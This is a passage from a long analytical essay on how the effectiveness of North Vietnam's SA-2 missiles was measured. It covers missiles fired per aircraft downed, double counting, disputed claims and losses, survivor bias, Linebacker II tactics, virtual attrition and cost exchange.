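The result for beacon jamming appears even more impressive. Nalty gives 495 missiles fired for three F-105s lost between December 1967 and 1 April 1968, or 165 missiles per kill. The F-105s were flying Iron Hand missions, which were attacks on missile sites.

But the 495 is hard to reconcile with the other counts. If the forum's total of 322 missiles for 1968 is right, then even if crews aimed all of those at the few Iron Hand F-105s, they would have had to fire another 173 at them in December. It seems likelier that 495 counts the missiles fired at all American aircraft in those four months, while the three losses include only F-105s that hunted missile sites. In that case 165 missiles per loss is too high, because some of the missiles were fired at aircraft on other missions, whose losses are not counted.

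The mechanism is sound, and two of the three lost aircraft had not been jamming the beacon. The number of missiles fired at the aircraft that did jam it is missing, so nobody can calculate how much the jamming helped.

### The Shrike's falling success rate

The Americans kept a similar measure for their own anti-radar missile, the Shrike. Werrell reports that its kill rate fell from 28 per cent of launches in 1966 to 18 per cent in the first quarter of 1967, so the number of Shrikes fired per radar killed rose from 3.6 to 5.6. This rise would prove that North Vietnamese countermeasures were winning, by the same reasoning that takes a rising SA-2 ratio as proof that American ones were.

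The Shrike hit figures are less certain than they look, because a radar that goes silent may have been destroyed or its operator may have switched it off. Analysts classed one of the Air Force's first 107 Shrikes as a confirmed hit and another 38 as probable hits. A hit rate of 28 per cent must therefore include many probable hits.

North Vietnamese crews learned to switch off their radars in time, but American equipment and tactics may also have caused some of the decline in early 1967. Nalty notes that the new pods made the Shrike's homing device less accurate and cluttered the scope that Wild Weasel crews used to find radars. The pods became standard equipment during those same months. Wild Weasel crews also began to fire Shrikes with little hope of a hit, to make an operator shut down his radar while an SA-2 was in flight. These shots would have counted as misses even when they worked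 as intended.

Later results show that the kill rate can be badly misleading, because the Shrike helped protect aircraft even when its kill rate was zero. Between April and June 1968 the Air Force launched 35 Shrikes in southern North Vietnam and caused no detectable damage. But radio intercepts showed that the radar crews were transmitting only briefly and at irregular intervals, which made it harder for them to see through American jamming.

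### How far the countermeasures led

The case for an American lead is strongest for Air Force fighter-bombers around Hanoi in the first nine months of 1967. Navy losses show roughly what the same missile crews could do to aircraft without noise pods, and the gap between Navy and Air Force losses is too large to be luck unless the Navy flew far more often.

It is weaker for American airmen as a whole. By the estimates above, missiles brought down about 56 aircraft in each of 1966 and 1967, although the North Vietnamese fired 63 per cent more missiles in the second year. Each missile had become less dangerous, but the missile force as a whole was as dangerous as before, and a country with a steady supply of Soviet missiles could accept this. Without the pods American losses would very likely have risen, but through most of 1967 the pods only held losses level.

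No comparison for 1972 is as good as the one with the Navy. The closest is Momyer's observation, which Werrell repeats, that only one of seven losses to missiles in Linebacker I happened inside a chaff corridor. This would mean that chaff protected aircraft very well if most of those that came within missile range were flying in corridors, but not at all if only about a seventh were, and Werrell does not give the share.

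## Who counted the missiles and the losses

Nearly all the counts used in these comparisons are American, including the counts of missiles fired at the Americans. The Americans knew their own losses well but had to estimate how many missiles had been in the air, while North Vietnamese crews knew their launches well but had to judge their hits from a radar screen or a flash in the sky.

### Counting missiles from the cockpit

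Werrell gives the number of missiles that airmen saw up to March 1968 as a range, 5,366 to 6,037, presumably because the studies he used disagreed. The high figure is about 12 per cent above the low one. For October 1967, the busiest month before December 1972, the estimates run from 590 to 740, a difference of 25 per cent.

Double sighting would produce a pattern like that. A missile's smoke trail is visible for miles, so two flights in different parts of the sky can both report it, and adding up the reports then counts the missile twice. This happens more often when more aircraft are in the air. An analyst can remove duplicates by matching reports on time, place and direction, but a pilot who has just dodged a missile may be vague about all of these. Strict matching therefore leaves some duplicates in the total, while looser matching can count two missiles fired from the same site five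 seconds apart as one.

Airmen also overlooked missiles. On 24 July 1965 the pilot in Leopard flight reported only two of the four missiles that the battalions fired. Cloud hid many launches. It was a serious problem during Linebacker II, the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, when the weather was clear for only 12 hours in 12 days.

An analyst with two independent lists of missiles can estimate how many nobody noticed. Suppose pilots report 60 missiles from a raid, radio operators listening for guidance signals report 50, and 40 missiles are on both lists. Together the lists contain 70 different missiles, which is probably too few. The pilots saw 40 of the operators' 50 missiles, or 80 per cent. If they also saw 80 per cent of the rest, the true total is 60 divided by 0.8, or 75, so five missiles went unnoticed. The method fails if pilots and operators tended to miss the same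 missiles, and it requires someone to match the lists missile by missile.

### Two totals for one war

Werrell counts 2,750 missiles in Linebacker I and 1,285 in Linebacker II. Adding the missiles observed up to March 1968 gives a total between 9,401 and 10,072. This total leaves out the quieter years and some of the fighting in early 1972, such as on 17 February, when North Vietnamese crews fired 81 missiles near the border with the South and shot down three F-4s.

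A second set of figures, usually attributed to Russian or Vietnamese accounts, gives a much lower ratio of missiles to aircraft downed. It counts about 5,800 launches and 1,046 American aircraft shot down over the whole war, while the United States admits losing about 205 to the missiles. The second set circulates without supporting firing logs or official reports, so it is weak evidence about the SA-2, but it shows how much the ratio depends on whose counts are used.

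| | 1,046 aircraft claimed by North Vietnam | 205 losses admitted by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5,800 launches attributed to North Vietnam | 5.5 missiles per kill | 28 |
| 9,401 to 10,072 launches counted by Americans | 9.0 to 9.6 | 46 to 49 |

An SA-2 missile had an 18 per cent chance of a kill by the top left figure, which would make it one of the deadliest weapons of the war, and a chance of about 2 per cent by the bottom right figure. The choice of counts changes the ratio ninefold, which is more than it changed between 1965 and 1968.

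The launch totals are difficult to reconcile. If American airmen saw at least 5,366 missiles by March 1968, a total of 5,800 leaves only 434 for the rest of the war, but Linebacker II alone used nearly three times that many. The 5,800 may originally have covered only the years up to 1968, as it falls well within the American range for that period. Or the Americans may have overcounted by 60 or 70 per cent, counting about two of every three missiles twice.

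The Soviet deliveries suggest that the Americans overcounted launches at least somewhat. The accounts that give 5,800 launches usually say that the Soviet Union supplied 7,658 missiles. If so, the Americans counted at least 1,700 more launches than North Vietnam had missiles. North Vietnam could not have fired more missiles than it received, so with 205 losses, it fired at most about 37 per kill. The delivery figure is no better documented than the others, but a supply officer could record it without having to spot missiles in the air.

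### Claims and admitted losses

The loss figure of 205 is much better supported than the other. Werrell attributes between 115 and 128 losses to missiles up to March 1968, 46 in Linebacker I and 18 in Linebacker II. He also mentions seven between February and April 1972. The total is between 186 and 199 if none of those seven is already counted among the 46.

The figure of 1,046 was probably calculated by multiplying a percentage by a total, not by counting claims. It usually appears with the statement that missiles caused 31 per cent of 3,374 American combat losses, and 31 per cent of 3,374 is 1,046. A figure calculated this way contains no information about individual shootdowns, so nobody can check it one aircraft at a time.

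Linebacker II allows a fairer test of North Vietnamese claims, because the loss of a B-52 was hard to hide. The Air Force had 402 B-52s in 1972, and a missing crew's families and squadron would notice. It lost 15 in Linebacker II. Werrell reports that North Vietnam claimed 38, while Smithsonian magazine's *The Missile Men of North Vietnam* puts the claim at 34. For aircraft of all types, Werrell gives 81 claimed and 27 lost. North Vietnam therefore overclaimed by a factor of two to three in this campaign, while the whole-war figures imply a factor of five.

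Nguyen Van Phiet, a North Vietnamese missile officer, told Smithsonian magazine that he launched 89 missiles during the war and hit 21 aircraft, or one for every 4.2 missiles. North Vietnam credited him with four B-52s. If there were 5,800 launches and 205 losses, his figures would mean that he fired 1.5 per cent of the missiles and scored 10 per cent of the kills. A very good crew in a busy area could well have beaten the average, but a hit rate nearly seven times as high is difficult to believe.

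Phiet dates his first kill, an F-105, to 22 October 1966. American records show no F-105 lost over North Vietnam that day, although one exploded on a bombing mission the day before. Phiet may have misremembered the date, or he may have fired at a different aircraft, which got away.

Some of the gap between claims and losses comes from definitions. The North Vietnamese shot down a reconnaissance drone two days after Leopard 02, and a battalion could honestly count it as a kill although no American pilot was missing. "Downed" and "lost" can also mean different things. The U.S. Army acknowledged losing 2,166 helicopters in combat in the whole war, while Werrell cites a source that says the enemy downed 5,600 and the Army recovered two-thirds of them. That would leave about 1,870 unrecovered, so the two figures may be compatible. Guns brought down most of those helicopters, but it can be just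 as unclear how to count a jet that crash-lands after a missile damages it.

### Wald's missing bombers

American records are reliable about how many aircraft failed to return, but much less reliable about why, because the people best placed to explain a loss were usually dead or in prison. Explanations of the losses are therefore prone to survivor bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from those who came back.

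In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found little evidence for the popular story about Wald and bomber armour. In the story, American commanders want to armour the parts where returning bombers have the most holes. Wald, a mathematician, tells them to armour the engines instead, where returning bombers have few holes because aircraft hit there did not come back. Wald did work on the problem in about 1943, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, but his memoranda give no advice about armour. The best support for the story is a later remark by W. Allen Wallis, another member of the group. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, while Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over the aircraft. If they did, a part with unusually few holes on the returning aircraft was one where hits were unusually deadly.

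The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses published as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, go beyond the story. Their main problem is to work out how many hits the missing aircraft took, using only the aircraft that returned. Casselman explains the method with an example in which 400 aircraft set out and 380 return. Of the returning aircraft, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five.

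Suppose that enemy fire caused all 20 losses, and that an aircraft has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit. Wald imagined the mission flown against dummy bullets, which mark an aircraft but cannot bring it down. Some number of aircraft would then come home with exactly two marks. With real bullets, only a share *q*² of them would survive, and 20 did, so the number must be 20 / *q*². The same reasoning applies to every other number of hits. Since 80 of the 400 aircraft were either hit or lost,

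32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the aircraft down. Working forward from the first hit gives an estimate for the missing aircraft.

| Hits | Returned | Estimated lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

A mechanic who inspected only the returned aircraft would find 102 hits, none of them fatal. By this estimate, there were about 134 hits in total, 20 of them fatal.

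The result depends on the assumptions. An aircraft with four holes may well be weaker than an undamaged one, so Wald also calculated limits for the chance of survival without assuming it was the same for every hit. Analysts later applied his method to data from Korea and Vietnam.

### What survivors could not report

Pilots who came home from North Vietnam could report that their defense against missiles had worked, whether they had dived or stayed in formation and trusted their pods. If 100 crews dive away from missiles and 95 survive, while another 100 rely on their pods and 85 survive, every returning crew has a success to report. An analyst can see the difference between the two methods only by finding out what each of the 20 lost crews did. In Linebacker II, according to Smithsonian magazine, the B-52 losses killed 43 airmen and left another 49 Americans in captivity. The prisoners could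 eventually explain what they had done, but their accounts reached the analysts only after their release, too late to help the next night's crews.

Survivor bias distorts the explanation of the ratio much more than the ratio itself. The count is least accurate when a lone aircraft is shot down and only its crew saw the missile, because that launch never enters the total. Even then, the omission lowers the ratio by at most the number of missiles fired at each lost aircraft, usually one to three, which makes little difference to a ratio of 50.

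Getting the cause of a loss wrong matters more. An aircraft that disappears into cloud over a defended area may have been shot down by a missile, a gun or a fighter, or may have flown into a hillside. Someone still has to record a cause, and readers of the resulting table can't tell a guess from an observation. Werrell's account of Linebacker II shows how large the effect can be. He attributes 18 of the 27 losses to missiles, three to guns and two to fighters, and gives no cause for the other four. Dividing 1,285 missiles by 18 losses gives 71 missiles per kill. If missiles also brought down the other four, the ratio is 58. Those four could all have been accidents, but without better information the ratio should be given as a range from 58 to 71.

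The missile batteries that remained to study were also survivors. Phiet's were attacked directly ten times, and he lived to give interviews. Memoirs are likely to omit the failures of a battery that was destroyed in 1966. Surviving crews may have been unusually skilled, which would make their ratios too low. But they may also have survived by keeping their radars off for longer, which spoiled their aim and would make their ratios too high. The direction and size of this error are uncertain.

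American estimates of the damage to missile sites don't help much. In the first nine months of 1966, airmen made 75 strikes on 60 sites and claimed to have destroyed 25 and damaged another 25. After Linebacker II, intelligence officers credited the attacks with half-destroying only two sites. They judged eight undamaged and could not tell what had happened to three. The site the Americans thought most effective, VN 549, had survived attacks by B-52s, F-111s and at least 11 anti-radar missiles. It earned that reputation partly because it was still there to fire night after night.

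The table shows how each error changes an analyst's estimate of missiles per kill.

| Error | Effect on the ratio | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Several crews report one missile | Too high | Matching the reports, or the number of missiles delivered |
| Nobody reports a missile | Too low | The battalions' firing logs, or an estimate from two independent lists |
| A missile kills its only witnesses | Slightly too low | The number of missiles fired at each lost aircraft |
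| A missile loss goes down as gunfire, an accident or unknown | Too high | Counting every doubtful loss as a missile kill |
| A loss to guns or an accident goes down as a missile kill | Too low | Counting only losses with good evidence of a missile |
| Missile crews claim aircraft that got home, or two crews claim the same one | Too low | The other side's loss records |
| Only surviving batteries tell their story | Unknown | Very little, if the lost batteries' logs are gone |

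Analysts can correct the errors from double sightings and false claims if they can obtain detailed records. For losses of unknown cause, they can usually set only an upper and a lower limit. Errors in the two counts can also cancel out, so a plausible ratio does not prove that either count is right.

### Gunners over the sea

The physicist Patrick Blackett joined Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command in August 1940, when its staff were comparing batteries by rounds fired per aircraft shot down. He later recalled that coastal batteries appeared about twice as good as inland ones. People suggested that the coastal guns had better positions, that radar worked better over water, or that German pilots flew lower and straighter there.

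Coastal batteries appeared to need fewer rounds per aircraft than inland batteries because their claims could not be checked. When an inland battery claimed an aircraft, someone looked for the wreck, and if there was no wreck the battery lost its claim. Nobody could look for a wreck at the bottom of the sea, so the coastal batteries kept their claims. Gunners everywhere claimed roughly twice as many aircraft as they shot down, but only the inland batteries had their figures corrected. If both groups really needed 20,000 rounds for each aircraft, the coastal batteries would have appeared to need 10,000.

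The same problem can arise whenever two groups' claims are checked differently. The comparison between the Air Force and the Navy around Hanoi largely avoids this problem because each service counted its own missing aircraft. The two services could still have differed in how they attributed losses to missiles.

### Rapier in the Falklands

Britain used Rapier, a short-range missile, to protect its landing in the Falkland Islands in 1982. Early British accounts credited it with downing about 20 Argentine aircraft, while counts based on Argentine losses credit it with one to three. For the same number of missiles fired, the lower counts make the ratio of missiles fired to aircraft downed about seven to 20 times as high.

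The crews could have claimed too many aircraft without lying. Argentine jets came in low and fast over water surrounded by hills, and ships, soldiers and missile crews all fired at them at once. A jet might vanish behind a ridge trailing smoke, and everyone who had fired would have a reason to claim it. If four crews claimed the same aircraft and an officer added up their reports, he would count four aircraft shot down instead of one.

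Argentine records offer a correction because they count lost aircraft rather than shots. An air force can list its missing aircraft, and each can have only one main cause of loss. That cause is still difficult to assign when several weapons were fired at the same jet, which may be why the low estimate is a range. Argentina might also have had reasons to understate its losses, but hiding the loss of 17 or more aircraft and their pilots for decades would be much harder than miscounting smoke trails in a battle.

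### Patriot in 1991

In the Gulf War, the American Patriot missile defended cities and bases in Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scuds. Scuds were ballistic missiles, so there were no returning crews to interview. In February 1991, before the war ended, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged.

Much of the argument that followed was about the word "intercepted". The Army later explained that it meant a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. A Patriot could cross a Scud's path and explode without destroying the warhead, which would fall and detonate on the ground. The physicist Theodore Postol and a colleague studied news film of the engagements and argued that Patriots had destroyed few warheads, if any. Patriot's defenders replied that ordinary television cameras were too slow to show what had happened at such speeds. In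 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded that the strongest evidence supported a warhead kill in only about 9 per cent of engagements.

That 9 per cent covers only the cases with good evidence, so it should not be read as Patriot's success rate. Patriots may have destroyed other warheads without leaving good proof. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to the Patriot radars because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The decision may have been sensible in a war, but it left the Army unable to prove its claims.

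### Evidence that can settle a claim

Analysts use the term "ground truth" for what really happened, established independently of the claims of those who fired or were fired at. Wreckage is often the best evidence of it. Part of a B-52's landing gear still stands in a small lake in Hanoi, and nobody disputes that the aircraft came down on the night of 27 December 1972. Fragments in a wreck can also show whether a missile or a shell hit the aircraft. But searchers have to reach the wreckage. Capt. David Earll, the F-105 pilot who vanished the day before Phiet's claimed kill, was missing for 20 years before searchers found his remains.

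The records of the side that lost the aircraft are better for counting losses, because they include aircraft that fell in the sea or the jungle. They also show when an aircraft claimed as shot down returned damaged. They are less reliable on the causes of losses, and governments may keep them secret or have reasons to adjust them.

Wreckage and loss records don't show how many missiles missed, so an analyst needs the battalions' firing logs, or radar recordings that show missiles and targets on the same clock. A recording can also match one missile to one loss, which would have settled whether Phiet hit the F-105. But a blip that disappears may be an aircraft diving below the radar's view, so even with a good recording, an analyst needs a loss record or a wreck to confirm the kill.

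## How changes in tactics alter the ratio, and the costs it leaves out

The number of missiles fired per aircraft downed leaves out much of the SA-2's effect on the American air campaign, even if every launch and kill is recorded perfectly. Pilots flew differently because of the missile, and the resulting harm to the campaign included bombs that fell farther from their targets and aircraft lost to guns.

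### Missiles above, guns below

American pilots at first attacked North Vietnam as they had practised for nuclear war, coming in low and fast and climbing just before the target. Ground fire caused heavy losses, so they began to approach at 15,000 to 20,000 feet, dive on the target and leave after a single pass. Losses fell, according to Werrell. The arrival of the SA-2 then made those heights dangerous, so pilots went back down to where most of the guns could reach them.

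Of the roughly 1,100 American aircraft lost over North Vietnam, guns brought down 72 per cent (about 790), missiles 19 per cent (about 210) and fighters 8 per cent. But some of the aircraft lost to guns were flying low only because of the missiles. If that was true of one in four, missiles were responsible for about 400 losses instead of 210, and the number fired per loss was about half the number fired per aircraft they shot down directly.

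Missiles indirectly led to some of the losses attributed to other causes, though nobody knows what share. On 27 July 1965, three days after the loss of Leopard 02, the Air Force sent 46 fighter-bombers against two missile sites. Gunners shot down three of them and two others collided, and the CIA reported that the raid had hit the wrong targets. In a similar attempt, naval pilots failed to find their site and lost six aircraft. The Air Force and Navy lost 11 aircraft in these two attempts, and none counts as a missile kill.

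Guns also did a lot of damage on their own. Werrell's figures imply that the United States lost about 640 aeroplanes to enemy action over South Vietnam between 1961 and 1968, and the SA-2 played almost no part there.

Jamming pods later let Air Force pilots return to medium altitude, though they bombed less accurately from there. Werrell cites an estimate that the earlier move to high approaches had increased the typical miss from under 300 feet to over 500. Against a small target such as a bridge, a bomb's chance of hitting falls roughly with the square of the typical miss, so pilots would need nearly three times as many bombs. Even if flying higher halved the loss rate, they would lose about 40 per cent more aircraft for each bridge destroyed.

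In 1972, guided bombs greatly reduced the number of aircraft needed to destroy a bridge. American aircraft had flown 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa Bridge and lost 11 aircraft without putting it out of use. On 13 May, four flights of F-4s with guided bombs brought down its western span, and all the aircraft returned. Sending far fewer aircraft against each bridge would have cut losses even if the SA-2 crews had been shooting as well as before.

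### When a miss is enough

A missile crew guarding a power station can succeed without hitting an aircraft. A fighter-bomber pilot who sees an SA-2 coming has to dive out of formation, and he may drop his bombs early so the aircraft can turn harder.

In an invented example, 40 aircraft in ten flights of four set out to bomb a power station. If the missile crews wait for good shots, they fire 20 missiles, bring down one aircraft and make two flights drop their bombs early. If they fire the same 20 missiles sooner, at long range, each missile is only a fifth as likely to bring down an aircraft, but six flights see the missiles coming and drop their bombs early. The ratio rises from 20 missiles per kill to 100, while the number of aircraft that still have bombs for the power station falls from about 32 to 16. A commander who wanted a good ratio would wait, even though firing early protects the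 power station better.

The ratio also rises when attackers avoid the best-defended places. From 22 to 24 December 1972, during Linebacker II, the B-52s stayed away from Hanoi. By Nalty's count, missile crews fired 63 missiles on those three nights and downed none of the bombers, a perfect result for the Americans by the measure of missiles per kill. *Patterns and Predictability*, Drenkowski and Grau's study of how Soviet advisers judged the campaign, calls the first of these nights a victory for Hanoi's defenders because the Americans did not attack their main objective. That judgment is generous, since the bombers hit the port of Haiphong instead and returned to Hanoi on 26 December. But the missiles had helped to keep B-52s away from the capital for three nights.

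### Three nights over Hanoi

President Nixon ordered Linebacker II to force North Vietnam back to peace talks. Its main weapon was the B-52, a heavy bomber central to American plans for nuclear war. On each of the first three nights, 18 to 20 December, the bombers came in three waves several hours apart. Every wave flew in from the west along the same route, bombed, turned sharply and went back west.

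The turn was a serious weakness because a B-52's jamming, like that of the fighters' pods, worked less well in a steep bank. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s in the war, believes the turn was left over from nuclear training, in which crews had to escape the blast of their own bomb. On the first night it also took the bombers into a headwind of at least 71 knots. Nalty reports that every hit that night came as they turned. The missile crews learned to fire salvos at the turning point. They also guided missiles with a radar designed for guns, which the Americans at first lacked the equipment to jam.

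Missiles brought down three B-52s on 18 December, none on the 19th and six on the 20th. Nalty counts 567 missiles over the three nights, or 63 for each bomber lost. That is close to the ratios for 1967 (57) and Linebacker I (60), which would usually be taken to mean that American countermeasures were working about as well as before. But the losses shocked the Air Force into changing its tactics.

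The ratio looked favourable to the bombers because it leaves out how many missiles each one faced. On these nights the missile crews fired almost two missiles for every B-52, so even at 63 missiles per kill they shot down about 3 per cent of the bombers. Werrell puts the loss rate for 20 December alone at 6.8 per cent. A bomber crew that flew ten missions at that rate would have had slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all. The nine lost bombers were nearly 5 per cent of all the B-52s in Southeast Asia.

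### Better tactics or fewer missiles

From 21 December the Air Force sent 30 bombers a night in a single wave. On the first of those nights, 24 of the 30 flew on east over the Gulf of Tonkin instead of making the sharp turn. Werrell writes that planners also varied the timing, headings and heights, although Drenkowski and Grau say the route in and the height were still the same on the 21st. After a pause on Christmas Day, 120 bombers approached from several directions on 26 December and attacked ten targets within 15 minutes.

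The table takes the number of bombers from Drenkowski and Grau, and the missiles and losses from Nalty.

| Nights | B-52s sent | Missiles fired | B-52s lost | Loss rate | Missiles per B-52 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 December | 294 | 567 | 9 | 3.1% | 63 |
| 21–24 December | 120 | 103 | 2 | 1.7% | 52 |
| 26–29 December | 300 | 212 | 4 | 1.3% | 53 |

The loss rate more than halved after the third night, but missiles fired per B-52 lost also fell, from 63 to about 53. The average missile was therefore at least as dangerous after the change of tactics as before it. Losses fell because the missile crews fired fewer missiles for each bomber, about 0.75 instead of 1.9. The six later losses are too few to show that the missiles had become slightly deadlier, but they make it unlikely that the bombers had become much better protected against each missile. If the new tactics had halved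 a missile's chance of a kill, the chance of six or more losses from 315 missiles would have been only about 1 in 24.

The drop in firing could have come from a shortage of missiles or from the tactics. Nalty thinks the North Vietnamese were obviously running out, and Werrell writes that they had none left by 29 December. But a shortage does not explain every night. On 27 December the crews fired 73 missiles and shot down two bombers. The Soviet report criticizes several battalions for firing at only one target on the 26th when they had enough missiles ready for at least three. They may not have had time to fire at more, because so many bombers arrived so close together.

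Tactics therefore probably did much to limit the firing on 26 December, while a shortage of missiles probably did much to limit it on the last two nights. The crews fired 71 missiles on those two nights without downing a B-52. At the campaign's average of 59 missiles per bomber downed, that would happen by chance about three times in ten, so it is weak evidence that the Americans had learned to counter the missiles.

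Missile crews who were running short may also have saved their missiles for good shots, which lowers missiles per kill even if the bombers are better protected. That could explain why the ratio shows no benefit from chaff when other evidence does. High winds blew gaps in the chaff on the early nights, and on 20 December all six lost bombers were 5 to 10 nautical miles outside it. The Air Force then switched from narrow corridors to wide blankets. By Nalty's account, about 84 per cent of the bombers had the planned cover from 26 to 29 December, and missiles hit none that were inside dense chaff.

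All four bombers lost on those nights came from the 16 per cent that chaff did not cover, which is much better evidence of chaff's effect than the figures from Linebacker I. If chaff made no difference, the chance of this happening would be less than one in a thousand. That calculation assumes that the four losses were independent and that the uncovered bombers were otherwise in no more danger than the rest, and neither assumption is quite true. For example, both bombers lost on 26 December were in groups of three from which one aircraft had turned back, leaving the other two with fewer jammers to protect them.

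### A disputed count and an agreed trend

Estimates of how many missiles were fired in Linebacker II differ by a factor of almost five. Werrell gives 1,285, and Nalty's nightly figures add up to 882. Drenkowski and Grau report an American count of 800 to 1,000 and a North Vietnamese and Soviet count of 266. The 266 is also uncertain, because the Soviet report describes 244 missiles fired at B-52s and an average of 3.3 for each of the 23 smaller aircraft it claims were shot down, which makes about 320 in all.

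Drenkowski and Grau think the Soviet count is probably accurate because the Soviet Union had to replace the missiles fired. The American count may include double sightings. It may also include launches that never happened, because receivers picked up the signals that precede a launch and crews often began the sequence without firing. With 15 bombers lost, the Soviet count of 244 missiles gives 16 per B-52, while Nalty's count gives 59 and Werrell's gives 86. The Soviet report gives 7.9 because it credits the missiles with downing 31 B-52s.

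But both sides' figures suggest that the crews shot better as the campaign went on. According to the Soviet report, crews needed more than 19 missiles for each B-52 they claimed in the first two days and 6.6 after that, an improvement by a factor of nearly three. Nalty's figures give 115 missiles per bomber lost on the first two nights and 45 on the rest, a factor of 2.6. The American figure for the first two nights depends on only three losses, so the close match between the two factors is partly luck.

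### Loss rate

Defences of Linebacker II usually cite the loss rate. *The Simulation-Reality Mismatch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010), by the retired American general John Michael Loh, compares the loss of 15 B-52s in 729 sorties with a forecast of one loss in every three sorties. Loh puts the actual rate at less than 2 per cent. It was 2.06 per cent, a difference that hardly affects his argument, but the choice of forecast matters more. Werrell gives the expected loss rate as 3 per cent, which makes the result look acceptable but not remarkable.

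Loh also credits the result partly to the systematic destruction of air defences before the bombers attacked their main targets. This is hard to reconcile with Werrell's account, in which the Americans did not target missile sites until 23 December and dropped only 3 per cent of the campaign's bombs on them.

The loss rate measures the danger of flying a mission, which missiles per kill leaves out, but it depends on which missions commanders choose to fly. In the first three nights, the Air Force lost 4.9 per cent of sorties by the newer B-52G and 1.6 per cent of those by the older B-52D. Missile hit rates differed by a similar ratio, at about 10 per cent against the G and 3 per cent against the D. Over the whole campaign, the loss rates were much closer, at 2.7 and 1.8 per cent. The Air Force had stopped sending G models with older jammers to the most dangerous targets, which made them safer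 without improving their equipment.

Recalled aircraft cause a similar problem. Drenkowski and Grau report that the second wave on 20 December turned back after the first had lost three bombers. A recalled bomber is either left out of the sortie count or counted as a safe return, even though the defence kept its bombs off the target.

The loss rate also depends on the denominator. The fifteen bombers lost were 2 per cent of the sorties but about 7 per cent of the 207 B-52s in the region. Drenkowski and Grau put the loss at 10 to 15 per cent of the available force, because they assume a smaller force and suspect that the Air Force left out bombers that landed but never flew again. The rate per sortie is more useful for estimating a crew's chance of surviving the night, and the share of the force lost is more useful for estimating how many more nights the campaign can last.

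### Virtual attrition

Virtual attrition is effort that a defence makes the attacker divert or waste without shooting anything down, such as escorts, detours and jettisoned bombs. From April to October 1972 the Air Force flew 9,315 sorties over North Vietnam, but only 2,346 of them attacked targets, and the rest supported the attackers. Werrell gives a ratio of 3.4 support aircraft to each attacker, and notes that the sortie counts leave out tankers and reconnaissance aircraft.

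If the Air Force had needed only one support sortie for each attack, the same 9,315 sorties would have produced about 4,660 attacks. On that assumption, the defences prevented half of the attacks the Air Force could have made, while shooting down fewer than 1 per cent of the aircraft sent. The attacking aircraft also carried fewer bombs, because jamming pods took up some of the space.

Extra flying also wears aircraft out. *How F-16s for Ukraine could harm Russia without taking a single shot* (Bohnert, 2023) estimated that Russia had used up the equivalent of 27 to 57 aircraft through additional flying since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, on top of the 84 to 130 it had lost to air defences, fighters and crashes. For example, if aircraft are planned to last 3,000 hours over 30 years, 100 of them each flying 100 hours more than planned in a year use up 10,000 extra hours, or the lives of more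 than three aircraft. Bohnert expected Ukraine's F-16s to increase this wear even if they never shot anything down. But Russia would have flown many of the extra hours to attack Ukraine anyway, so Ukrainian defences caused only part of the wear.

Virtual attrition is hard to measure mainly because it requires a guess about what the attacker would have done otherwise. Different parts of a defence can also claim credit for diverting the same aircraft. The Soviet report credits North Vietnam's fighters, which flew only 31 sorties during Linebacker II, with tying down a large force of American escorts. Some of those escorts also attacked radars and missile sites, so the missile crews could claim them too, and adding the two claims would count those aircraft twice.

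### Kopp's case for counting both

In *Surface to Air Missile Effectiveness in Past Conflicts* (2010), the defence analyst Carlo Kopp objects to ranking weapons by how many aircraft each shot down, because guns and missiles made each other more effective. Aircraft that flew below the missiles' reach came within range of the guns, and climbing above the guns' reach exposed them to missiles. To compare missile systems, Kopp prefers the number of kills per round fired in each engagement, the inverse of missiles per kill, but he warns that reliable counts of rounds are hard to find.

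Kopp thinks analysts judging what missiles contribute to a campaign should count more than kills per round. They should include the effort the attacker spends on suppressing or evading the missiles, and every aircraft it loses in the process, whatever weapon brings it down. By that standard, he considers the SA-2 the most effective part of North Vietnam's air defences, even though guns shot down far more aircraft.

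Kopp's best example is the B-52, which flew too high for most guns. He argues that the Air Force would probably have lost none of them in Linebacker II if North Vietnam had had no missiles. Werrell's account supports him, attributing all 15 losses to missiles and reporting that guns damaged only one B-52.

Other parts of Kopp's argument are weaker. Kopp writes that a large share of tactical sorties in Linebacker II, including much of the low-flying F-111's work, was flown against missile sites, but Werrell describes F-111s opening each of the first nights with attacks on airfields and various other targets. Flights that laid chaff or jammed radars support Kopp's point better, since they were needed largely because of radar-guided weapons, though they dropped few bombs on missile sites.

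Kopp also states that the F-111 had the lowest loss rate of the 1972 campaigns because it flew beneath the missiles' reach. In Linebacker II the Air Force lost two F-111s in 148 sorties (1.4 per cent) and two F-4s in 283 bombing sorties (0.7 per cent). These figures do not support the claim, though two losses of each type are too few to rank the aircraft.

The two things Kopp wants to count can also move in opposite directions. Between 1965 and 1968, kills per missile fired fell by about five-sixths, while the Americans added pods, Wild Weasels and jamming aircraft to counter the missiles. Kopp offers no way of weighing one trend against the other, so his approach gives a fuller account of the missiles' effect but no single score.

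### Cost exchange

Cost exchange compares what the two sides spend on an engagement. For a missile force, the cost of downing an aircraft is the number of missiles per kill multiplied by the price of a missile. Nalty values the aircraft Leopard 02 at $2 million. At 60 missiles per kill, a defender spends less than that only if each missile costs under about $33,000. But North Vietnam received its missiles as Soviet aid, so it probably worried more about running out than about the price.

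The same measure became popular in news reports about the Red Sea, where the US Navy used missiles costing about $2 million to shoot down $2,000 drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this comparison leaves out the value of what the missile protects. If the drone threatens a $2 billion warship, the missile pays for itself by lowering the chance of losing the ship by a tenth of a percentage point, even without counting the crew.

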